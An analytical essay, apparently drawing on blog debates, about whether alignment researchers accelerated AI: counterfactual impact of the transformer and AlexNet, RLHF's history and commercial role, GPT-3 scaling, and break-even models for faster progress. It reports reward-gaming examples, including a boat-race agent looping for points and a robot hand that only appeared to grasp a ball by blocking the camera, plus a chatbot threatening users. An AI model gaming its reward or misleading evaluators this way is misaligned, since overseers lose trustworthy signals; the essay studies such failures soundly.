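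These results suggest that a typical paper hardly mattered and that the transformer paper mattered a great deal. But its effect on the date of AGI depends on how soon someone else would have found something as good. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 77 at 2017 budgets. Computing budgets were doubling about every six months, so without the transformer the field could have made up a factor of 7 in about 17 months by spending more, and a factor of 77 in just over three years. This assumes that investors would have kept paying despite worse results and that nobody else would have invented the transformer in the meantime. With rivals working on the same problem, a delay of one or two years seems more likely.

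### Whether others would have done it anyway

There is a good case that deep learning would have advanced without any one group's work. Gamers paid for the development of faster chips, which would have become cheaper whatever AI researchers did. Groups in several countries were training neural networks on these chips before 2012. Companies with billions of users and photographs had obvious uses for programs that could sort pictures or translate text. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results could be improved simply by waiting for "faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

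Conjecture, an alignment company in London, rejected this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Paul Christiano, who had defended some of his own research partly on the grounds that others would soon have done it. Conjecture argued that the market for ideas is inefficient because few people work at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known and companies began to train models to do it.

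Conjecture also argued that progress grows exponentially, so a small step early on can have large effects later. This is only partly right. Suppose capabilities double every year and someone makes a discovery that raises them by 10 per cent. The gap between capabilities with and without the discovery keeps growing, but the world reaches every later level only about seven weeks sooner, however early the discovery came. An early step brings AGI forward by more than that only if it also speeds up growth, for example by attracting investors. AlexNet did attract investors, so the argument has some force in that case.

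Conjecture thinks the field arrived at its current kind of AI by accident. In its view, the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew researchers towards single, very large models, which it considers among the worse options for safety. Researchers might instead have settled on symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, or divided problems into parts for smaller LSTMs. The intermediate steps of such systems would presumably have been easier to check. Conjecture accepts that some alternatives would have been worse, such as a powerful agent that had learned only from rewards and knew no human language.

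The history of neural networks partly supports this view. Most experts avoided them for years, and not only because computers were slow. Ho and colleagues mention an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy trained LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network with modern techniques and, without making it larger, cut its errors by 60 per cent. More researchers and better ideas could have made neural networks work better decades earlier. Progress might also have come later if fewer people had persisted with them. The transformer's advantage was also fairly small in small models, so researchers without much money had less reason to switch.

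The field seems less likely to have stayed with a safer design for long. If the advantage of transformers grows with scale, the first company to build a large one would have pulled ahead of competitors using LSTMs, who would then have copied it, as the ImageNet contestants copied AlexNet. Developers would probably have needed an agreement to keep using a safer kind of AI once something more powerful was available. Chance could easily have changed the dates by several years, but it probably had less influence on the field's direction.

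### The ordinary researcher

A typical researcher in 2005 or 2012 had only a tiny part in all this, but a tiny part of a catastrophe could still be serious. Suppose 10,000 researchers contributed equally to bringing AGI forward by ten years, or about nine hours each. Suppose also that each year of delay would have lowered the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Losing ten years would then have added one percentage point of risk, and each researcher's share of that would be one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths per researcher.

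This calculation exaggerates one person's effect. If one of the 10,000 had chosen another career, another applicant would have taken the job, and other people would have made most of the same discoveries. If they had made up 99 per cent of the loss, the figure would drop to 80 deaths, which would have to be weighed against any good the research did in medicine and elsewhere. The harm disappears if an extra year at that time was useless, and becomes a benefit if the extra year was harmful.

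Conjecture warns that if every alignment researcher excuses himself in this way, their small accelerations quickly add up. This is a fair point about a few dozen people who read the same forum and could agree on a policy. It applies less well to thousands of researchers in different countries, most of whom had never heard of the problem and none of whom could decide whether the whole field would stop.

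These researchers also had little reason to heed the warnings that existed. In 2005 a neural network researcher could have found I. J. Good's old paper or the Singularity Institute's website. But the institute was writing about a program that would redesign its own code, which had little in common with a neural network that read postcodes, and most experts thought neural networks were a dead end. By 2012 the warning was easier to find, and Legg had publicly called AI his main worry for the century. But *Superintelligence* was not published until 2014, and the best networks in 2012 could barely distinguish dog breeds.

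Hinton is a harder case because his share was much larger. Suppose AlexNet, which he and two others entered in an image-recognition contest in 2012, brought the deep learning boom forward by a year, and that this brought AGI forward by three months. That would be about six times the effect estimated earlier for Yudkowsky's help to DeepMind. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it. For AlexNet the excuse is largely true, though somebody else might have taken another year. A better excuse is that in 2012 he did not expect machines to become dangerous so soon.

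### Where to stop

If Hinton's group helped to cause dangerous AI, so did the gamers whose purchases funded the chips it used and the people who labelled photographs for a few cents each. So did Alan Turing, the Greeks who developed logic, and the ancestors whose hands happened to be good for making tools. It would be silly to blame these other contributors, even though each was necessary in some sense and the gamers may have had a larger counterfactual effect than any AI researcher.

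It is sensible to limit blame to people who had some reason to foresee the danger and could realistically have acted differently. This clears the gamers and nearly everyone who worked on neural networks in 2005. But it awkwardly puts most of the blame on people who listened to the warnings, even if they did less to speed up AI than people who never heard them. It could even give people a reason not to listen.

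Avoiding this requires counting careless ignorance as a fault too, at least in people with the power and time to find out more. By 2016 the heads of the large corporate labs had heard that their work might be dangerous, and they could have paid someone to examine the claim properly.

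## Human feedback and GPT-3: capabilities work done for the sake of alignment, 2017 to 2020

Some of the people who did most to make AI more capable between 2017 and 2020 had thought carefully about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. They believed it could, and went to work at AI laboratories for that reason. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving developed ways of training AI systems on people's judgements, and Amodei also led the effort to build much larger language models. They expected both projects to help alignment research, but both also helped to produce ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 brought heavy investment into AI.

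### How training on people's choices works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a machine. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

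In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program learns the reward from people's choices instead. With a language model, the first step is to have the model write two answers to the same question and ask a person to pick the better one. After people have made thousands of these choices, researchers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

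P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88 per cent. When a person chooses an answer to which the reward model gave a low probability, training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's.

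The language model then writes a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a few thousand human choices can guide a very long training run. But the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and with enough training the language model will find bad answers that happen to score well. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

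reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models would write this answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model is a thousand times more likely than the original to write the answer, the penalty is about 0.7 points.

### The experiments

Christiano and Amodei published the first large test in 2017 with a colleague at OpenAI and three researchers at DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Jan Leike. They used simulated robots and Atari games, because language models were still very weak. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which clip showed better behaviour.

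On eight robot tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as programs that received the true score. With 1,400 comparisons, which a computer generated from the true score, they did slightly better. The results on seven Atari games were mixed. After 5,500 human comparisons, the program failed to finish the first level of *Q\*bert*, but in the driving game *Enduro* it did better than a program trained on the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking a car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour. Writing a reward for backflips by hand took them two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

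One failure in this work shows why Christiano did not consider the method a complete solution. The researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp a ball, but the people comparing the clips rewarded what looked good to them, and the hand learned to hold itself between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

OpenAI's researchers then applied RLHF to language models, and in 2019 they used 60,000 comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 to summarise articles. It learned to copy whole sentences, probably because the people comparing summaries checked accuracy quickly and copied sentences are rarely wrong. In another run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. People had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text while the researchers were asleep.

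The results improved in 2020, when the same group trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries. As the researchers optimised summaries more strongly for the reward model's scores, those scores kept rising, but beyond a certain point people liked the summaries less and less.

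InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, did the same for requests of all kinds. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and compared the model's attempts. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. Applying RLHF to the largest model took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, told Ngo that the result probably exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had trained the model to please these same contractors. She may be right, although people who had taken no part in the training gave similar ratings.

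The model was a hundred times smaller, which made it far cheaper for a company to run, and customers liked it better. By 2022 it was therefore hard to deny that RLHF had commercial value. But that doesn't settle whether Christiano was wrong to work on it in 2017, or how much difference he made.

### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano explained his reasons in early 2023. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected the simple form of this to have problems, because people cannot judge work they do not understand and a system might behave well only until it no longer needed their approval.

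Christiano was more interested in methods for overcoming these problems. He proposed iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI to answer questions too hard for either alone, and researchers train a better AI on the answers. Irving proposed having two AIs debate while a person judges. Leike proposed using AIs trained by RLHF to help people evaluate the next generation. All three methods depend on training a system with a small number of expensive human judgements, which many researchers in 2017 considered impractical. Christiano wanted to show that this was practical, so that other people would take the harder problems seriously.

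Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who asked Ngo for a fuller account of the benefits, defends this order of work in the comments on *What just happened?*. If researchers try debate first and it seems to work, they can't tell whether the arguments helped or whether the AI only benefited from the judge's ratings, as it would have under RLHF. They need results from the simple method for comparison. Testing a simple method for this purpose is normal scientific practice, and it is a good reason for somebody to have tried RLHF.

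It is a weaker reason for trying it as early as 2017. Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar techniques to start giving interesting results with one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but he underestimated the scale needed by about two orders of magnitude. He said he could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems better suited to small models. He found this the most convincing argument that his work had achieved little. If the argument is right, work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 brought its commercial benefits closer but did little to advance the methods meant to follow it.

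Ngo thinks the follow-up work mostly never happened. He says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking of AI behaviour to other AIs instead of developing principled ways for people to do it. His judgement covers only the years up to 2026, and Marks, whose team works on this problem, would disagree with it.

### Habryka's objection

Christiano also denied that RLHF had sped up AI much. He thought it did not yet matter much to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected alignment researchers' accidental contribution to be small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to make systems more powerful. He also argued that holding progress back creates an overhang, which leads to a larger jump later.

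Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT. RLHF seemed to him to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled that people who disagreed had argued that if RLHF were so valuable, companies with no interest in safety would already be working on it. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, he knew of no other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own version of RLHF.

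Christiano thought it mattered more that underlying models had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, and that anyone could use it. The public had not realised how good language models already were, so he thought a product that showed this was bound to cause a shock. He believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

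There is some direct evidence on this last point. OpenAI had sold text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers. In November 2022 it released text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. A few months later Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, also known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought such a product could not succeed commercially, and that this showed how much RLHF was worth. Others thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

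Both could be right about the part they looked at. Another participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many terrible ones. This would barely show up on a typical test, but it could determine whether a large company worried about newspaper headlines releases the product at all.

Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano and adds in brackets, apparently by mistake, that the larger GPT-3 had already learned from sample answers. The 175-billion-parameter model in that comparison was ordinary GPT-3, so the comparison measures the combined effect of sample answers and RLHF. But OpenAI's raters also scored InstructGPT higher than models that had learned only from sample answers, and in Christiano's own experiment on summaries, RLHF improved results more than a tenfold increase in model size did. Imitating sample answers was probably a poorer substitute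 for RLHF than Christiano claimed. It is hard to say how much poorer, because ChatGPT might have become popular even with noticeably worse answers.

### From ten billion dollars to two weeks

To quantify the harm, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's success advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and he attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF. Christiano first called this totally unreasonable. He said that if every event had effects of that size, they would add up to a thousand times the actual variation in AI investment.

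He later withdrew part of this objection because independent effects do not add up in that way. Suppose that investment typically varies by $100 billion up or down. A hundred independent events that each move it by $10 billion would account for all of that variation, because the squares of their effects add up, so 100 × 10² = 100². A single product could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other events had effects as large.

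The two also found they had been thinking of different totals. Habryka estimated that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks.

He did not show his working, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Like a one-off discovery, a permanent increase in investment brings every later level forward by a fixed time:

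time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + extra share)

Companies' computing budgets were doubling about every 26 weeks. An extra 2 per cent is 0.029 of a doubling, so it puts spending about five days ahead, and an extra 5 per cent puts it about 13 days ahead. The gain is smaller if investors spend the additional money in 2023 only. The extra sum is worth one to two and a half weeks of spending at the 2023 rate, but only a few days' worth once spending has quadrupled. Christiano estimated the gain in this case at less than a week.

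The calculation assumes that progress depends only on the total amount invested, that the average dollar from ChatGPT's success is as useful for AGI as any other, and that ChatGPT raised the level of investment but not its growth rate. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and some of the errors would make the estimate much too low.

The total may be too large. One participant pointed out that if four technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each could hire some 55,000 people, which seemed implausible for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The participant guessed that the four together spent about $50 billion. If so, an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 20 per cent and would gain nearly seven weeks.

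Habryka also thought that much of the money would pay for research aimed directly at AGI, making it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI spending, which mostly pays for applications. This, along with a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, brought his estimate to eight to sixteen weeks. He worried even more that Microsoft and Google had entered the race in earnest, because he thought they would be harder to regulate. Someone replied that large companies often welcome regulation because they can afford the costs and their smaller competitors cannot.

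The assumption about growth matters most. If ChatGPT's success shortened the doubling time of investment from 12 months to 11, investment would reach eight times its starting level after 33 months instead of 36, which is three months sooner rather than two weeks. UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half when he read this. According to figures that Ngo quotes, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A one-off increase of a few per cent describes what happened poorly, although much of the later money would have come anyway as the models improved.

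On the other hand, the public would soon have found out what language models could do anyway. Christiano expected this to happen at the latest with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, releasing ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most three and a half months. His own overall estimate of the release's effect was one to four weeks. But this limit applies only to the timing of ChatGPT's release, not to the effect of RLHF. OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4, so both products would have been worse without it.

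If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures. On Christiano's figures, and with a smaller share for RLHF, it brought AGI forward by a few days. The example about growth suggests that even Habryka's figure could be too low. Only part of any such effect is due to the work of 2017 to 2020, since someone else might have developed RLHF in 2021, still in time for ChatGPT.

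### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

Christiano told Habryka that the best argument against the safety community's work at OpenAI was that people motivated by safety had helped to train the large language models, and that this argument had little to do with RLHF.

OpenAI's first model of this kind, GPT-1, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever in 2018. It had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. GPT-2 could sometimes write a convincing page of prose. GPT-3 could also do tasks that nobody had trained it for, such as simple translation or arithmetic, when its prompt included a few examples.

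Amodei led the work that took OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Around 2018 he wrote a long internal document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that simple methods would become far more capable with enough computing power and data. For GPT-3 he used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 processors, while all of OpenAI had owned 600 in the summer of 2017.

According to *What just happened?*, Amodei justified this in significant part by saying it would help alignment. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving similarly told Sebastian Mallaby that OpenAI's researchers had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then thought, "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei also told Hao that since nobody knew what AGI would look like, he wanted to practise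 on systems that posed some of the same difficulties. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

The argument about alignment was partly right. GPT-2 was a poor subject for research on human values, and the more ambitious methods turned out to need even larger systems than Christiano had expected. But the most successful alignment experiment of 2020 got good results from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, and the famous InstructGPT model was the same size. So researchers could have shown that RLHF worked on language without building a model as large as GPT-3. Christiano seems to have thought at the time that scaling was a mistake. He told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, although Mallaby lists him among those who favoured it.

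In January 2020, four months before OpenAI described GPT-3, a group that included Amodei published a paper on scaling laws. They had trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the models grow. When data and computing power are plentiful, it depends on the number of parameters N like this:

error = (N₀ / N)^0.076

N₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, doubling the size of a model lowers the error by only 5 per cent. A model with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion should have an error about 30 per cent lower. The researchers found similar curves for the amount of text and the amount of computing, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network had little effect on the error.

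A gain of 5 per cent per doubling is small, but the curves showed no sign of levelling off, and small improvements in prediction turned out to bring large improvements in what a model could do. Researchers could also use the curves to estimate the error of an enormous model from experiments on small ones, before paying to train the enormous one. Such estimates help safety researchers anticipate what is coming, but they are at least as useful to an executive deciding whether to spend $100 million. Ngo says that the paper also did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

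Ngo first used the paper as evidence against Amodei, arguing that he had been unwilling to hold back even something that sped up AI so directly. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the results secret for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo had inferred Amodei's view from his position as senior author, and he withdrew the claim. He still finds it hard to see why a team would publish against its leader's wishes. The delay reduces the blame more than the harm, because OpenAI used the results itself in the meantime and the rest of the field had to wait only about six months for them.

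### Ngo's history of the three laboratories

In *What just happened?*, Ngo extends this account to DeepMind and Anthropic. He worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He argues that alignment researchers at the three laboratories advanced capabilities so much that "alignment research" no longer means anything distinct.

According to Ngo's account of OpenAI, ChatGPT drew heavily on WebGPT, an earlier system that answered questions using a web browser. John Schulman, who led the WebGPT work, suggested that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because OpenAI had removed the unreliable browser and kept the question-and-answer format and RLHF.

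Ngo remembers plans at DeepMind for a huge virtual environment named Gaia, where agents would repeat part of evolution by hunting and eating one another. Irving argued instead that language already contains what people have learned from the physical world, so a model could learn a great deal from text alone. He and Jack Rae started Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and the chatbot did follow explicit rules of conduct, but the work also helped DeepMind build Gemini, Google's main commercial model. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

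Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper described a general assistant as a laboratory for alignment and said it was time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo considers this absurd because no such assistant existed yet. Anthropic had to build one before aligning it, and the result was the predecessor of Claude, the chatbot it now sells. He also accuses Amodei of ignoring how much his own work at OpenAI contributed to the race that Anthropic says it wants to make safer.

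Some of the researchers also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because all three groups built language models and then added reinforcement learning. But someone could consistently fear agents trained only by reinforcement learning and still accept a little of it at the end of training, because RLHF penalises a model for moving far from what it learned from human writing. Marks agrees that language models have been safer than the likely alternatives.

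Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they aim for should not have great power, but he says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. By his account, some of these people also expected AGI soon. Leike predicted in a 2019 talk at DeepMind that it would arrive in about six years, and Amodei thought much the same. Both expected AGI too soon, but someone who believed in 2019 that it was six years away, and worked on larger models anyway, needed a very good reason.

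The people Ngo names have answered only parts of this. Christiano's main defence is from 2023. Ngo finds it defensive and says its first version did not even mention ChatGPT. When Irving left to join the British government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work in laboratories both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for accepting this were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". A commenter who is apparently Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom Ngo praises, agreed with most of the history but said it did not describe his own reasoning. He remembered telling colleagues that WebGPT was obviously not a good way to make models honest.

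Marks gave the most detailed reply. He thought he would have made the same decisions as Christiano, and accepted that he should change course if those decisions had made things worse. But he was not persuaded that they had. He argued that the most obvious faults of an AI product are often alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell their systems, and evidence that it did so is therefore little proof of harm. He did reject one of the excuses, calling the arguments about overhang half-baked in retrospect.

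Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when the leaders of each country could find sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks thought this applied mainly to people who want their own side to win. He suggested that other researchers are more like medics, who take part in a war they would like to stop, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison with engineers and extended it into a story about a group of people in 1905 who foresee a terrible war between the great powers. They talk so much about the destructive power of modern weapons that governments set up new research departments, and some of the group's leaders take jobs there, working on more accurate targeting to spare civilians. Their weapons are so accurate that investment in arms soars. Targeting is a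 better comparison for RLHF than medicine is, because both targeting and RLHF make a product more useful to the people who buy it.

Yudkowsky, the strictest critic of the laboratories, had publicly praised the 2020 experiment on summaries, which also counts against the idea that everyone should have known better. He liked that the researchers had realised their method would break under too much pressure, and had measured how much it could take. Ngo had not known about this praise, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

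### When the others think the same way

Most of the people in this history believed that somebody else would soon do the same work. The same argument came up in the auction of Hinton's group and in OpenAI's founding, but it is weaker here because, as Ngo points out, the people most likely to have built a ChatGPT in OpenAI's place were also researchers motivated by alignment, and they were using the same argument to excuse their own work.

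Suppose, for example, that three groups of safety-minded researchers are close to releasing a popular chatbot. The first will be ready today, the second in four months and the third in seven, and nobody else will be ready for two years. If only the first group gives up, the chatbot arrives four months later. If only the second or the third gives up, nothing changes. Each group can truthfully say that it makes little or no difference. But if all three give up, the chatbot arrives two years later, a delay six times the sum of the delays they could cause separately. Shapley values, which researchers use to divide the credit for progress between algorithms and computing power, would assign about eleven months of the two years to the first group, seven to the second and six to the third.

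So whether the defence works for the community as a whole depends on how far behind the outsiders were, and in language models they were not very far behind. Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters in 2019, Google one with 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020, all before GPT-3. If these companies had kept making their models ten times larger every year or so, they would have reached GPT-3's size in 2021. But they were partly responding to GPT-2, and none of them had Amodei's confidence that another tenfold increase would be worth the money. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 would have come one to three years later without the community. One commenter on Ngo's history put the whole community's effect on AI progress at two to four years at most, which is also a guess.

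Outsiders were close to a chatbot too. By 2021 Google had developed a fluent one called LaMDA, without RLHF, but decided not to release it. Some of its engineers left and opened Character.AI to the public two months before ChatGPT. Google held back in large part to protect its reputation, and RLHF makes chatbots less likely to say embarrassing things. Without RLHF, large companies might have waited another year or two while small ones with less to lose released theirs.

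Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 is the best evidence for the defence. It had a usable version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT and, by its own account, held it back for fear of speeding up the race. This restraint gained the world a few months at most, and some people now regret it because Anthropic could have had the larger share of users and influence. But the example also supports Ngo, because OpenAI employed many people who shared Anthropic's fears, and some of Anthropic's founders had been their colleagues until the year before. If the two groups could not agree to wait, it was hardly because they were strangers or because OpenAI's staff had never heard of the problem.

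People who use the replaceability defence also have to apply it to the good their work did. Habryka complained that researchers explaining RLHF's value for safety had told him it would probably not happen without them, and a commenter on Ngo's post called the general pattern a kind of accounting fraud. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, its benefits for alignment would also have come a year later. Christiano accepts this, and thinks that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in science, so one has to compare how much sooner the good and the bad effects came. That is the right comparison, but it means that replaceability alone cannot show that the work was worth doing.

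Ngo's rule is to decide as if one were choosing for everybody in a similar position. The rule is demanding for a junior engineer, since the others may not follow it. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion, as when 307th imagines an industry that every worried person has left. It applies most clearly to people whose decisions many others copied. Christiano had persuaded a large part of the alignment community that it could study systems like the ones companies were already building. He seems to have opposed the scaling but did not criticise it in public, and his presence at OpenAI made the company's plans look more respectable. Amodei had more direct influence. He had 10,000 processors to use, and the strongest competitors over the next two years were companies that hired his colleagues or that he founded himself.

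## If GPT-3 had been built in 2010: when does faster progress become harmful?

Christiano thinks faster AI progress was probably good for the world until about 2020. In a 2023 reply to Conjecture, he argued that the world would probably have been in a better position if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020. AI might have reached its early 2023 level by 2018, but further scaling would then have been slower, because researchers would already have found the easiest improvements and companies would already have been paying for larger training runs. Safety researchers would have done more good work, and everyone else would have had longer to respond to the danger from advanced AI.

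In reality, AI took less than three years to get from GPT-3 to the systems of early 2023. In Christiano's imagined history it takes eight, so although GPT-3 arrives ten years early, the later systems arrive only five years early. The world loses ten years without anything like GPT-3 and gains five years with models at or above its level. Whether this is better depends on how much more people can do about the danger once such models exist.

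### The break-even point

Suppose that a discovery makes AI a year more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and that this brings the arrival of dangerous AI forward by b years. The world loses one early year and gains 1 − b later years. If an early year is worth E and a later year is worth L, then

net benefit = (1 − b) × L − E

The gain makes up for the loss exactly when

L / E = 1 / (1 − b)

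For example, suppose models like GPT-3 would have arrived in 2020 and dangerous AI in 2040. A discovery brings the models forward to 2019 and, with b at 0.5, dangerous AI to the middle of 2039. People have one year less without such models and half a year more with them. The discovery helps safety overall if a year with the models is more than twice as useful for making AI safe as a year without them.

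| b | Later time gained for each early year lost | How much a later year must be worth to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | as much as an early year |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 2 early years |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 4 early years |
| 0.9 | about 5 weeks | 10 early years |
| 1 or more | none | no amount is enough |

Christiano called a b of 0.5 very plausible because AI progress also depends on things that take time, such as making better chips, training people, building products and persuading investors to spend more. These speed up when AI looks more impressive, but he thought they speed up by less than a year for each year that AI gets ahead. By another estimate from the same debate, which is consistent with his view, capabilities research accounts for less than 30 per cent of what brings powerful AI closer, and the rest comes from sources like cheaper computing and experience with products.

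He also thought that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe would be, though he expected the average difference to be smaller. If later work is ten times as valuable, faster progress does more good than harm whenever b is below 0.9.

The value of b could be almost anything. One participant in the debate imagined knowing exactly how many years remain until AGI and having a button that instantly completes half of the remaining research, after which research stops until the original schedule catches up. Pressing the button gives safety researchers years to study the better systems without changing the date of AGI, so b is 0. The same participant also imagined a world in which AGI is only one unused method away. Anyone who finds that method brings AGI forward by the whole remaining wait, and none of that time is regained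 later.

If capabilities grow exponentially, b is 1 for a one-off improvement and greater than 1 if the improvement also attracts investors who make AI grow faster. It could be negative if an impressive system frightened governments into slowing the field.

### When the balance turns

Christiano thought faster progress went from good to bad on balance "sometime around GPT-3". Conjecture replied that it fully agreed, but would put the change at GPT-2, or at a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. The two models came out little more than a year apart.

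Christiano and Conjecture differ more in their reasons than in their dates. Christiano was comparing the value of time at different stages, while Conjecture was mainly concerned that the success of these models had drawn the field away from safer designs. If Conjecture is right, GPT-3 in 2010 would have committed the field to the wrong approach ten years earlier, and it is hard to see why anyone who believes this should welcome an earlier GPT-3.

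By Christiano's reasoning, faster progress must become harmful at some point. As more people work on safety and have better systems to study, the current year becomes more valuable, so there is less to gain by trading it for a later one. The value of b also tends to rise near the end, because little else remains to slow AI down.

Suppose that dangerous AI arrives in 2030, that the value of a year doubles every three years until then, and that any time gained comes at the end. If b is 0.5, faster progress helps until 2027, when a year is worth half as much as one at the end. If b is 0.75, it helps until 2024, and if b is 0.9, only until about 2020. So someone who thinks faster progress became harmful at GPT-3 has to believe that b is quite high, that the value of a year was close to its maximum by 2020, or that dangerous AI will arrive later than 2030 but time gains value more slowly than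 assumed here.

Christiano's figures do not fit his turning point very well. If b was 0.5 and later work was ten times as valuable, faster progress would still have been clearly good in 2023, when he considered it probably bad. He seems to have been aware of this. He thought it fairly likely that he would later conclude that really good safety work began only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks, and that even the progress of 2023 had been beneficial. But he added that if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close, current progress could do significant harm.

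To judge past actions by a turning point, we also need to know when they had their effects, not just when they took place. OpenAI was founded several years before either proposed date, but it sped up AI most after 2019. Christiano's early work on human feedback had its main commercial effect later, through ChatGPT.

In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, his defence of that work, Christiano (2023) guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He did not consider it a major harm if something like ChatGPT came a week earlier, since people were doing so little in a typical week of 2018 to reduce the risk.

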